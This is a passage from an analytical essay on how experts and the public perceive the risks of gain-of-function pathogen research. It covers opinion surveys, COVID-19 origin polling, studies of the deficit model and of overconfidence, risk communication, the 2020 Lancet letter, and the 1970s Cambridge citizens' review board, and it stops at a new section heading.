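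The last explanation is that experts see less danger in work that pays them or gives them status. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found that toxicologists' views differed depending on whether they worked in industry, universities or government. Toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal tests can predict a chemical's effect on people, much as Fouchier and his critics later argued about ferrets. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) cites similar evidence from nuclear power, where university scientists rated the risks higher than scientists with closer ties to the industry.

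Johansson spent two years observing and interviewing scientists at universities in Sweden and California. The engineers who developed new nanomaterials spoke of them with affection and played down the risks. The toxicologists who tested them emphasized how unpredictable they were and thought some might be highly dangerous. Both groups had the same ideas about how to behave safely in a laboratory. Engineers have a stake in a material's success and toxicologists have a stake in the belief that it needs testing, so the disagreement does not show which group was biased. The two groups had also studied different things. The 2024 survey of virologists and epidemiologists had the same problem.

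These explanations can all be partly true, and a survey that questions experts and the public once cannot tell them apart. Other designs could.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Experts' estimates are closer to known death rates, and people who learn the facts move towards the experts |
| Values | Two groups give the same estimates of deaths but different ratings of risk |
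| Familiarity | The same people become less worried over the years although their knowledge has not changed |
| Self-selection | People who enter a field were already less worried beforehand, or worried people are more likely to leave |
| Institutional interest | Scientists' ratings change after they move to an employer with a different stake |

A study could collect most of this evidence by following several thousand science students from before they chose a specialty. Each year, researchers would ask them to estimate deaths from a set of hazards, rate how risky those hazards were, and report where they worked and what they worked with. The researchers would need to keep surveying those who left for other careers, because surveys at scientific meetings miss them. The effect of knowledge is easier to test by experiment, because researchers can give the facts to a randomly chosen half of a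 group and see whether that half becomes less afraid.

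## Surveys of public opinion on pathogen research

In 2017 a team at the University of New South Wales measured how worried members of the public were before and after telling them about dangerous pathogen research. The team informed everyone instead of a randomly chosen half, which makes the results harder to interpret. MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research*, thought it was the first survey of the general public on the subject. Since then pollsters have often asked Americans where Covid-19 came from, and occasionally what they think of gain-of-function research.

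### Before and after reading about the research

For a survey by MacIntyre and colleagues, a company recruited people from an online panel to match the populations of Australia and the United States by age, sex and other characteristics. The researchers excluded 52 of the 604 people who finished because their jobs in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement might bias them. Of the remaining 274 Australians and 278 Americans, 77% had not heard of dual-use research of concern. MacIntyre and colleagues also cite a survey of 933 medical students in Pakistan, almost 60% of whom had never heard of it.

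The participants answered questions, read background information and case studies, and then answered the same questions again.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering influenza viruses is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |
| Not confident that engineered viruses are in secure storage | 35% | 52% |
| This kind of genetic engineering might threaten my health | 49% | 55% |
| The risk of a laboratory accident is high or very high | 29% | 42% |
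| The risk of bioterrorism is high or very high | 34% | 44% |

Before reading about the engineering of flu viruses, 200 people found it acceptable, 154 found it unacceptable and 198 were unsure. MacIntyre and colleagues write that a majority found it unacceptable at this stage, but this is true only if everyone who was unsure is counted as an opponent.

About two-thirds of the participants (367) gave the same answer to this question both times. Of the other 185, nearly four in five became less favourable. Among those who had been unsure, 73 switched to "unacceptable" and 19 to "acceptable". Among those who had found the research acceptable, 36 switched to "unacceptable" and 37 became unsure. Only 20 people who had found it unacceptable changed their answer.

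Men were more willing than women to accept the research, both before and after reading. After reading, people with more education rated accidents and bioterrorism as less risky than people with less education did, although education had made no detectable difference to these ratings beforehand.

We can't tell how much of the change came from the information, because no control group answered the same questions twice without reading it. Repeated questions about bioterrorism and stolen pathogens could make people uneasy, and some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers expected. If high ratings for accidents had risen by 5 percentage points in a control group, for example, the information would account for only 8 points of the 13-point rise.

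The choice of information is a bigger problem. MacIntyre and colleagues call it factual and non-partisan, but accurate information can still push readers in one direction. A true story about a laboratory accident will probably worry people, while one about a vaccine may reassure them. Two of the researchers, Adam and MacIntyre, had also taken a side. In *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017), they argued that the expected benefits had yet to appear while significant risks remained. This doesn't prove that the information was slanted, and virologists who do the experiments would have been no more neutral. The team could have asked a supporter and a critic of the research to agree on the text.

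MacIntyre and colleagues acknowledge that their framing might have biased the answers. Their results show that people became more worried after reading this particular material, at least for the few minutes until they answered again. This is weak evidence about how information in general affects worry, but it counts against the assumption in the flu researchers' 2012 letter that a clearer explanation would calm the public.

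### Asking about a term that few people know

By May 2026, after five years of congressional hearings on gain-of-function research, only 15% of likely voters were "very familiar" with it and another 23% "somewhat familiar", according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026). Most (55%) were not very or not at all familiar, and the rest weren't sure. Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026) adds that half of Republicans were familiar with the research, compared with 30% of Democrats.

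Survey respondents who don't know a term have to rely on what the question tells them. In 2021, Schulte's *Poll*, in *The Hill*, reported a large majority in favour of pathogen research. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025) found opinion much more divided, but the two questions were very different.

| | June 2021 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 950 registered voters | 1,140 adult citizens |
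| Question | Should medical research keep working with viruses to find cures, even if it might create deadlier mutations, or stop, even if vaccines and cures might come more slowly? (paraphrased) | Support or oppose "Restricting gain of function research on pathogens and toxins that could increase their harmfulness" |
| Favourable to the research | 67% | 43% |
| Unfavourable | 33% | 34% |
| Not sure | None reported | 22% |

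The 2021 question describes the research as a search for cures, which makes it hard to oppose. Much of the disputed work has a different aim, such as learning which changes would let a virus spread between mammals.

The 2025 question has other faults. It doesn't explain the term, and people who wanted less of the research had to say they supported restricting it, so someone answering in a hurry could easily choose the wrong answer. YouGov also put the question in a list of Trump administration policies, alongside reopening Alcatraz as a prison, and began asking it two days after President Trump signed his order on the research. Trump voters supported restrictions by 59% to 24%, while Harris voters opposed them by 64% to 17%, so some respondents were probably giving their opinion of Trump.

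Rasmussen Reports asked voters whether they believed Anthony Fauci had been truthful about federal money for gain-of-function research, which it defined as increasing the transmissibility or harmfulness of a virus that could infect people. The answers were 36% yes, 43% no and 21% not sure. They measure opinion of Fauci rather than support for the funding, since someone could think he lied and still want the government to pay for the experiments. In late May 2025, YouGov asked about banning American scientists from using federal grants to pay foreign collaborators, which would have covered the NIH money that reached Wuhan. The public split almost evenly, 39% to 40%, but the ban would have applied to every field of science, so the result doesn't isolate opinion on pathogen research.

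A better question would describe one kind of experiment in plain words, state the main benefit and the main danger scientists see in it, and ask whether the government should fund it, forbid it or do neither. Pollsters could present the benefit first to half the sample and the danger first to the other half, to see how much the order matters.

### Where people think Covid-19 came from

The results of polls on the origin of Covid-19 also depend heavily on wording. Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab* (2020) reports answers from the first weeks of the pandemic. The Week's *Poll* reports the results of a 2021 Politico-Harvard survey. In *COVID-19* (2025), YouGov asked people whether it was true or false that "a laboratory in China was the origin of the virus", regardless of whether someone had created the virus or it had mutated naturally.

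| Date | Answer blaming a laboratory | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Most likely created in a laboratory: 29% | Most likely came about naturally: 43% |
| 2021 | Came from a laboratory: 52% | Came from an infected animal: 28% |
| March 2025 | Chinese laboratory definitely or probably the origin: 61% | Definitely or probably not: 15% |

These figures do not show that belief in a laboratory origin doubled in five years, because the two questions differed. Someone who thought a natural virus had leaked from a laboratory would be counted in the first column in 2025 but not in March 2020, when the answer specified that the virus had been created. The 2025 question also named only one possible origin, which may have raised agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers.

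Polls by the same company are easier to compare. YouGov (2023) reports that the share of Americans who thought COVID-19 definitely or probably originated in a Chinese laboratory rose from 54% in May 2020, within months of the outbreak, to 59% in mid-2021 and 66% in March 2023. The share then fell to 61% in March 2025 and 57% that May, according to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*.

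News can change survey answers quickly. In early 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US Energy Department had concluded, with low confidence, that a laboratory leak was the likely origin of the coronavirus. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* (2023) reports that belief in a leak rose by 7 percentage points in about a week, to 51%.

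Many people who blame a laboratory for COVID-19 suspect that the release was deliberate. In March 2025, 44% of Americans told YouGov it was definitely or probably true that someone had released the virus on purpose, while 32% said this was false. US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, but they agree that nobody created the virus as a weapon.

Europeans blamed a laboratory less often. *Outsciencing the scientists*, which covers seven countries, reports that natural spread from animals was the most common answer in every country except Ukraine, where it was deliberate release. But in all seven, at least a third of people thought the virus had come from an accidental or deliberate release.

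### Comparing the public with experts and forecasters

The virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists surveyed in 2024 gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%, and the superforecasters gave it an average of 74%. These averages can't be compared directly with the 57% of Americans who blamed a laboratory in May 2025, because that figure is a share of people. A fairer comparison uses the share of each group that leaned away from a natural origin. About one in five scientists gave other explanations at least an even chance, and 10 of the 54 superforecasters thought an accident most likely. Suspicion of a laboratory was therefore about three times as common among the public as in either group.

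A World Health Organization group of 27 experts spent three years studying the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 it concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But it had not received much of the information it needed to assess a laboratory leak, and it considered the origin unresolved until more evidence arrived. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that many virologists who study the origins of pandemics find the evidence for an animal origin overwhelming, while US intelligence agencies are more divided. Some of the agencies favour a laboratory accident with low or moderate confidence.

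Experts and the public may disagree partly because they know different evidence. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, found that the earliest known cases clustered around the Wuhan market, and estimated a one in 10,000 chance of that pattern if the virus came from a laboratory. Few people have studied maps of those cases, but many know that Wuhan has a coronavirus laboratory and that China has withheld information. China's secrecy also matters for Worobey's estimate, which would be too low if officials had looked for early cases mainly around the market.

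Opinions about the origin of COVID-19 are a poor guide to opinions about research policy. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* infers from the 2023 poll that Americans would be more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research. But two years later, many more people blamed a laboratory than wanted to restrict the research.

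| May 2025 | Chinese laboratory was the origin | Support restricting gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 20% |
| Independents | 51% | 34% |
| Republicans | 81% | 49% |
| All | 57% | 34% |

The two columns come from different polls that month, and the faults in the question about restrictions may have lowered its numbers. Both beliefs are more common among Republicans, but party loyalty could explain both. Scientists can favour stricter rules without blaming a laboratory for Covid-19. Wain-Hobson, the virologist who opposes gain-of-function research of concern, reports that most of the specialists in the 2024 survey suggested tougher governance whichever origin they were asked to assume for Covid-19. Nine in ten of the specialists expected the next pandemic to come from nature.

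### Why fear can survive reassurance

None of these pollsters asked people why an expert's assurance hadn't calmed them, so the explanations rest on indirect evidence. Engineered viruses are new and could kill many people, and these qualities raise ratings of dread and unknown risk. Trust probably matters too. In the survey by MacIntyre and colleagues, the largest change was in confidence that engineered viruses were stored securely. Ordinary people can't inspect a laboratory's freezers, so they have to rely on the people who run the laboratory.

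The people who assure the public that pathogen research is safe often do the research themselves, which makes their assurances weaker evidence. Someone who is still worried after hearing them may therefore have understood them and had a good reason to discount them.

People exposed to a risk may also resent that nobody asked them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) wrote that Americans had "neither consented to nor in most cases been informed of the risk", although their taxes often paid for the research. Telling people that an accident is unlikely doesn't answer this complaint. *What We Don't Know About Public Perceptions of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an April 2025 survey of 1,017 American adults in which 61% thought the public should have a say in whether and how society adopts new discoveries. The question was about using discoveries,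 so some of the 61% might still leave the approval of experiments to scientists.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who helped develop the psychometric approach, argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He had asked students how news stories about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in the people running it. Bad news, such as a cover-up, lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic pointed out that an accident is a definite event that everyone notices, while years of safe operation produce no news.

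This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that journalists expose a hidden accident at a well-run laboratory in 1% of years and at a badly run one in 20% of years. By Bayes's theorem, each year without a scandal multiplies the odds that a laboratory is well run by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. One scandal divides those odds by 20, and it would take about 14 years without another to restore them. Whenever scandals are rare and much more common at badly run laboratories, one scandal will outweigh many years without one.

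Survey results conflict on whether trust in scientists has fallen overall. The Shorenstein Center at Harvard reports that the share of Americans with high trust in scientists dropped from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. By contrast, *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* reports that 33% of 2,035 people said their trust had risen during the pandemic, while 7% said it had fallen. The second survey relied on people remembering how much they had trusted scientists before. Asking the same question in different years, as in the American figures, measures change better but can't identify the cause.

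People who distrust scientists are more likely to believe that someone released the virus deliberately, according to *Outsciencing the scientists*. Distrust could lead to the belief, or the reverse, or both could come from a general suspicion of authority.

### The *Lancet* letter of 2020

The best-known assurance of the pandemic is a letter in *The Lancet* that dismissed talk of a laboratory origin as "conspiracy theories". Its 27 signatories wrote that scientists had overwhelmingly concluded that "this coronavirus originated in wildlife", and declared no competing interests. Emails released later showed that the letter had been drafted by Peter Daszak, president of EcoHealth Alliance, the Wuhan institute's American partner. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller statement of his interests.

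The signatories meant the letter as a show of solidarity with scientists and doctors in China, who were sharing data on a new disease while facing rumours that the virus was a weapon. Daszak later stated that neither he nor EcoHealth Alliance had received money from the Chinese government. In July 2021 many of the signatories wrote to *The Lancet* again, saying that the strongest evidence still pointed to a natural origin and that no scientifically validated evidence directly supported a laboratory leak. Four years later, the World Health Organization's advisory group also leaned towards a natural origin.

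Even so, the letter was a poor assurance. The signatories treated an open question as closed, as the biologist David Bahry complained, and readers could not take Daszak's stake into account because he had not declared it. If he had, they might have given the letter less weight in 2020, but journalists would not have had a hidden interest to uncover the following year.

The New Atlantis argues that virologists brought the crisis of public doubt on themselves by treating the control of their research as a technical matter for specialists. The letter fits that argument, but the polls don't show how much it reduced trust, since none of them measured trust before and after the revelations about Daszak or whether people had heard of the letter. The timing suggests its effect on beliefs about the origin of the virus was limited. According to YouGov, most Americans already blamed a Chinese laboratory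 in May 2020, a year before *The Lancet* published the fuller statement. Between March 2023 and May 2025, when the letter's faults were well known to anyone following the dispute, the share who blamed a laboratory fell from 53% to 40% among Democrats and from 85% to 81% among Republicans.

The widening gap between the parties suggests that politics has also shaped opinion. Felicia Goodrum, the first-named signatory of the virologists' 2023 statement, told NPR in July 2026 that Senator Rand Paul was pursuing the origin of Covid-19 "to sow distrust in science and scientists", Michigan Public reports. Later that month, Fauci appeared before Paul's committee and refused to answer its questions, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans confident that Fauci had given trustworthy health information fell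 from 55% in April to 50% in August. Either Paul's accusations or Fauci's silence could have caused the fall.

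## Experiments on whether information reduces fear

When 39 flu researchers paused their experiments in 2012, they promised to explain the work more clearly, apparently assuming that people feared it because they did not understand it. Social scientists call this idea the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) traces it to surveys in the 1980s, which found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science. Scientists worried that they would lose funding if the public distrusted them, and many concluded that opposition to things like nuclear energy would shrink if people learned the facts.

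If the deficit model is right, people who know more science should be less afraid of it, which a survey can check. Teaching people science should also make them less afraid, but testing that takes a randomized experiment, and most of the research consists of surveys.

### How closely knowledge and approval are linked

Allum and colleagues gathered the raw data from 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They used raw data rather than published results because journals are more likely to print striking findings than dull ones. Participants had answered true-or-false questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (they don't), and said how far they agreed with statements such as "modern science does more harm than good". The team calculated how well knowledge predicted favourable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education.

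The average result was 0.08, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the better informed of two people picked at random would be the more favourable about 53% of the time. The link varied with what people knew and what they were judging.

| Knowledge of | Attitude towards | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
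| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

General scientific knowledge was almost unrelated to people's attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology was a better predictor. Allum and colleagues write that it restored the link to about its usual strength, but their coefficients add up to only half of the 0.14 for science in general. None of the attitudes they analysed concerned pathogen research. They also cite a British study in which people who knew more science were less favourable to research on human embryos.

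Nevertheless, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation between general knowledge of science and general approval of it in all but one of the 144 countries in a 2018 survey.

These are all correlations, so knowledge need not be the cause. People who already like science probably read more about it and remember more of it. Allum and colleagues said only that the link needs explaining, not that knowledge produces approval.

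### Well-informed people who disagree more

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. If learning more about a technology made half the population two points more worried and the other half two points less worried, the average would not change, but the two halves would end up four points further apart.

There is a similar pattern with climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked them how much risk climate change posed. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05 for scientific knowledge), whereas the deficit model predicts that they would be more worried, since most climate scientists are. The researchers then divided people by their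 beliefs about how society should work, using categories derived from the Cultural Theory that Sjöberg criticized. People who favoured equality and collective action were more worried than those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, and the gap was widest among the people with the highest scores.

Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists who started the surveys of risk ratings in the 1970s, later looked for the same pattern on other subjects. *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) used a national survey of Americans on six issues. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Drummond and Fischhoff worked, they measured education by highest degree, science classes taken and knowledge of general science facts. Beliefs about stem cell research, the big bang and human evolution followed religious and political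 identity, and beliefs about climate change followed political identity alone. On these four issues, the gap between groups was wider among people with more education and knowledge.

Genetically modified food did not fit the pattern. It is controversial, but not because parties or churches have taken sides, and Drummond and Fischhoff found that better-informed people were no more likely to split over it by politics or religion. They inferred that scientific knowledge may help people defend positions they hold for other reasons. Drummond suggested that educated people may be more aware of what their side expects them to say, or more confident that they can win an argument. The survey could not show which explanation, if either, was true. On all six issues, people who trusted science more were more likely to accept the scientific findings.

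Other researchers have found divisions on topics where Drummond and Fischhoff did not. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* cites work in which the best-informed members of different social groups were the most divided over nanotechnology and genetic testing. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* describes a survey in which people who knew more about modified food were more likely to think it safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to blame it on humans.

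Pathogen research may be moving from the first of these situations to the second. Republicans are already much more likely than Democrats to want gain-of-function research restricted. If party loyalty shapes what people think of the experiments, better explanations may give each side more arguments for its position, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

### Opponents who overrate what they know

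People can also be wrong about how much they know. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed genetically modified food, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), and how well they thought they understood it. The participants then answered 15 true-or-false questions on general science and genetics. Each answer earned between −3 and 3 points, depending on whether it was right and how sure the person was.

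With each step up the scale of opposition, people scored 1.35 points lower on the quiz but rated their own understanding 0.26 points higher on a 7-point scale. Across the whole scale of opposition, that adds up to about 8 fewer points on the quiz and 1.6 more in self-rated understanding. Among the most extreme opponents, people with lower quiz scores tended to rate their understanding higher.

The researchers tested several other explanations. They reversed the order of the questions, in case people who had just declared strong opposition felt obliged to claim that they understood the subject, and this made no difference. Food safety or health was the main reason given by 73% of opponents, rather than something unrelated to genetics, such as the power of seed companies. The pattern remained after the researchers took education into account. It also appeared for gene therapy, a medical use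 of genetic engineering, but not reliably for climate change.

A second survey of 1,559 people in the United States, France and Germany gave more mixed results. Stronger opponents thought they knew more in all three countries, but they clearly knew less only in the United States. Fernbach and colleagues suspected that they had missed a real difference in France and Germany, because stronger opponents had scored significantly lower in 20 of 25 European countries in an older survey.

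Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*. Their five studies covered seven issues, including vaccination and nuclear power, as well as attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines and precautions. In general, the people most opposed to the scientific consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most, although this was not true of every issue.

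Neither team gave strong supporters a separate place on the scale. On a scale that starts at "no opposition", an enthusiast and someone who has never thought about the subject get the same score. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues corrected this in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023), a survey of 2,051 British adults. Participants with strong opinions about genetics, for or against, were more confident that they understood it. The correlation between strength of opinion and confidence was 0.24 on one question and 0.30 on another. A quiz of 12 textbook questions showed that only the strong supporters' confidence was justified. The most negative groups were small, with 47 people on one question and 29 on the other.

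Overconfident opponents may be reasoning well from a single false belief. Fonseca and colleagues imagine someone who believes that only modified tomatoes contain genes. She might sensibly worry that the genes could get into her body when she eats one, as a pesticide might. Correcting her belief might be enough to remove the fear.

### Does a little knowledge make people overconfident?

A different research team measured overconfidence without asking people to rate themselves. Suppose two people each get six answers right on a 13-question quiz. The first says "don't know" to the remaining seven questions, and the second answers all seven incorrectly. They have the same score, but the second person thought she knew things that she didn't.

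Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, applied this idea to 84,469 interviews from 34 countries. If *k* is the share of questions a person gets right and *c* is the researchers' measure of confidence, based on how seldom people say "don't know", the curve that fitted their data was roughly:

c = −k² + 2k + 0.1

A person who judged her own knowledge accurately would have *c* equal to *k*. On this curve, the gap between the two is 0.1 for someone who gets no answers right and 0.35 for someone who gets half of them right. People with intermediate knowledge also tended to have the most negative attitudes. Lackner, Francisco and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes*, reported the same pattern in four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning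 30 years.

Part of this peak may come from the quiz itself. Someone who knows nothing and guesses at every true-or-false question will get about half of them right, so she will seem to have middling knowledge and high confidence, while someone equally ignorant who admits it will score zero and seem modest. A person who gets nearly everything right has few questions left to get wrong. Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it makes it doubtful that everyone with a middling score has a little knowledge. LIP, a Portuguese physics laboratory where some of the team worked, also cautioned that the results do not show cause and effect, and that the measure might not suit surveys that penalize wrong answers heavily.

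These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Fernbach and colleagues, who found that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least. Fernbach and colleagues sorted people by their opposition to that one technology, while Lackner and colleagues sorted them by knowledge and asked about science in general. The strongest opponents of modified food can score lower on knowledge than other people without being the least informed people in the country.

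### Teaching the facts

None of these surveys tested what happens when people learn something new. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) taught students the basic science of genetic modification in a five-week experiment. The students became more favourable to modified food, more willing to eat it and less likely to think it risky. This supports the deficit model better than any correlation does, at least for students who spend weeks on a subject.

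Other attempts have been less successful. Fernbach and colleagues, summarizing earlier research on genetically modified food, found little evidence that teaching people changes their attitudes much, and noted that it sometimes has the opposite effect. Such backfires seem rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) gave more than 10,000 people factual corrections on 52 political issues and found none that made people believe the false claim more firmly.

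Information is likely to calm people only when the facts are reassuring. Most scientists consider genetically modified food safe to eat, so a student who learns more about it has good reason to worry less. Someone who learns about pathogen research may discover that laboratories have mailed live anthrax by mistake. In the survey by MacIntyre and colleagues, the participants who became more worried after reading about dual-use research may have understood it well.

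### Telling people what most scientists think

A simpler approach is to leave out the science and tell people how many scientists agree. Surveys had suggested that this might work, because people who think scientists agree on something are more likely to believe it themselves. But that correlation could also arise because people assume scientists share their opinions. *The (im-)moral scientist?* reports that people's own opinions about vaccines, evolution and modified food strongly predicted what they thought scientists believed.

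Experiments can separate the two because researchers decide at random who gets the message. Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*. After one message about the scientific consensus, people's estimates of how far scientists agreed rose by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the scientific claim rose by only 0.12. If we compared a random person who saw the message with one who did not, the person who saw it would give the higher estimate of scientists' agreement about 65% of the time, but would believe the claim more strongly only about 53% of the time. The effects were much the same for climate change and genetically modified food.

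The largest single test had a similar result. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 10,527 participants messages about the agreement among climate scientists. The standard message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but it moved their own beliefs about climate change by no more than about 0.1 and did not directly increase support for public action.

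A small effect may still be worth having if the message costs little to send and reaches millions. But a message about pathogen research that is both true and useful is hard to write, because scientists are openly divided over the experiments. A health agency could truthfully tell the public that most specialists in the 2024 survey expected the next pandemic to come from nature. Someone can accept this, though, and still think that a particular flu experiment isn't worth the danger.

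### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists often fear that if they admit doubts, the public will stop listening. Covitt and Anderson (2022), in *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science*, cite research in which people took an admission of uncertainty as a sign that a finding was less credible. They also point out that scientists discuss uncertainty at length in journal articles but often omit or simplify it when they address the public.

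Experiments suggest that the fear of losing public trust by admitting uncertainty is exaggerated, at least when scientists express the uncertainty in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a single figure, and others read the same figure with either a range or a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, and most of that reduction came from the verbal warnings.

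Audiences also respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. Giving ranges and probabilities generally had a good effect on audiences or none, while reporting that experts disagreed usually had a bad one. In pathogen research, the ranges are wide because the experts disagree, so it is hard to give a range without also revealing the disagreement. Fouchier's estimate, for example, lay far outside the range that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave.

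*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested different descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read a description that was open about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it. But they trusted the health authorities more, and were less drawn to conspiracy theories, than people who read vague reassurances. The vague reassurances did not make people more willing to be vaccinated.

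This gives a laboratory a reason to keep its doubts to itself if it only wants approval for its next experiment, but a laboratory that expects to need the public's trust after an accident should probably be open about them now. When the doubts are justified because an estimate of risk is based on guesses, readers who trust the estimate less after learning this are judging it more accurately.

### What overconfidence reveals about a critic

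In these studies, fierce critics of a technology tended to know less than they thought. But the studies describe group averages, and the differences are modest, so they give a virologist little reason to dismiss a particular opponent. In the American survey by Fernbach and colleagues, the correlation between opposition and quiz scores was about −0.21. If we picked two participants at random, the stronger opponent would have the lower score only about 57% of the time. Asking a critic a few questions about viruses would be a much better way to find out whether she understands them.

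The quizzes also test only basic scientific understanding. Knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms doesn't help someone estimate how often laboratory workers infect themselves. The strong supporters of genetics in Britain knew their textbook science well, but nobody asked them about accidents, so we can't tell whether their confidence about laboratory safety was justified.

A more serious problem is that researchers often treated disagreement with scientists as the thing to be explained. Light and colleagues chose issues with a substantial scientific consensus. Treating disagreement this way is reasonable for vaccination or evolution, where the consensus rests on a great deal of evidence and an overconfident opponent is probably mistaken. In other surveys, however, people could count as negative for holding opinions that many scientists share. One of the two statements Fonseca and colleagues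 used was that "many claims about the benefits of modern genetic science are greatly exaggerated". Bahry, the biologist who accused virologists of overselling risky experiments, might well agree with a similar statement about virology.

If a pollster used the same method to study opponents of gain-of-function research, rating their opposition from 1 to 7, Lipsitch and Ebright would probably score high and say that they understood the subject. Only their quiz scores would distinguish them from the overconfident opponents of modified food. Fonseca and colleagues allow for informed opponents, and give the example of geneticists who oppose editing the genes of human embryos.

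A critic who fails the quiz may still have a sound argument, like the accountant who corrected the virologist's sum. A critic's ignorance matters more when she asks people to take her word for something.

The measure that Lackner and colleagues used could help in that case if both sides take the same test. Before a public debate, the organizers could ask the virologist and her critic 20 factual questions about the experiment, the virus and the laboratory's accident record, and let them answer "don't know". The audience could then compare their correct answers to see who knew more, and their wrong answers to see who was more inclined to claim knowledge they didn't have.

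## Citizen panels and review committees in practice

An audience could use a quiz to find out which of two debaters knows more, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow the experiment. In a few American cities, people with no specialist knowledge have helped make that decision. The cases in Cambridge, Boston and Alameda are well known because people fought over them, so they show what is possible when laypeople get involved but not what usually happens.

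### Cambridge: a citizens' board studies DNA research

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms and puts them into living cells, often bacteria. It was new in the mid-1970s, and some biologists feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread an unfamiliar disease. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for this work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with containment roughly equal to today's biosafety level 3. Harvard's biologists disagreed about the danger. Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald opposed the laboratory, while colleagues who wanted to use it thought the risk was remote.

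Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, took the dispute to the city council that summer. After hearing scientists on both sides, the council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments. The city then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, none of whose members did recombinant DNA research. They included a former mayor who ran a fuel business, a nun who worked in a hospital, a doctor, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science.

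They spent about four months on the question. Most of them had to learn some molecular biology before they could follow the argument. They questioned scientists from both camps and held a mock trial at which each side could cross-examine the other. This let them see whether the experts could answer each other's points, which is one of the kinds of evidence Goldman recommends to novices.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's safety rules. It also wanted better training for laboratory staff, more testing of the bacteria, a community representative on each university's safety committee, and a city committee to oversee the work. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month. Because the NIH's rules did not bind private companies, the board asked for federal rules that would cover everyone.

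The decision looks good today. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Companies such as Biogen may have liked knowing what the city would require, although they also had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT. The good result doesn't show that the board estimated the risk well, because a board that approved the work without thinking would have had the same result. But the Cambridge members did learn enough to recommend practical safeguards, and they didn't decide on fear alone.

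### Boston: residents challenge a risk assessment

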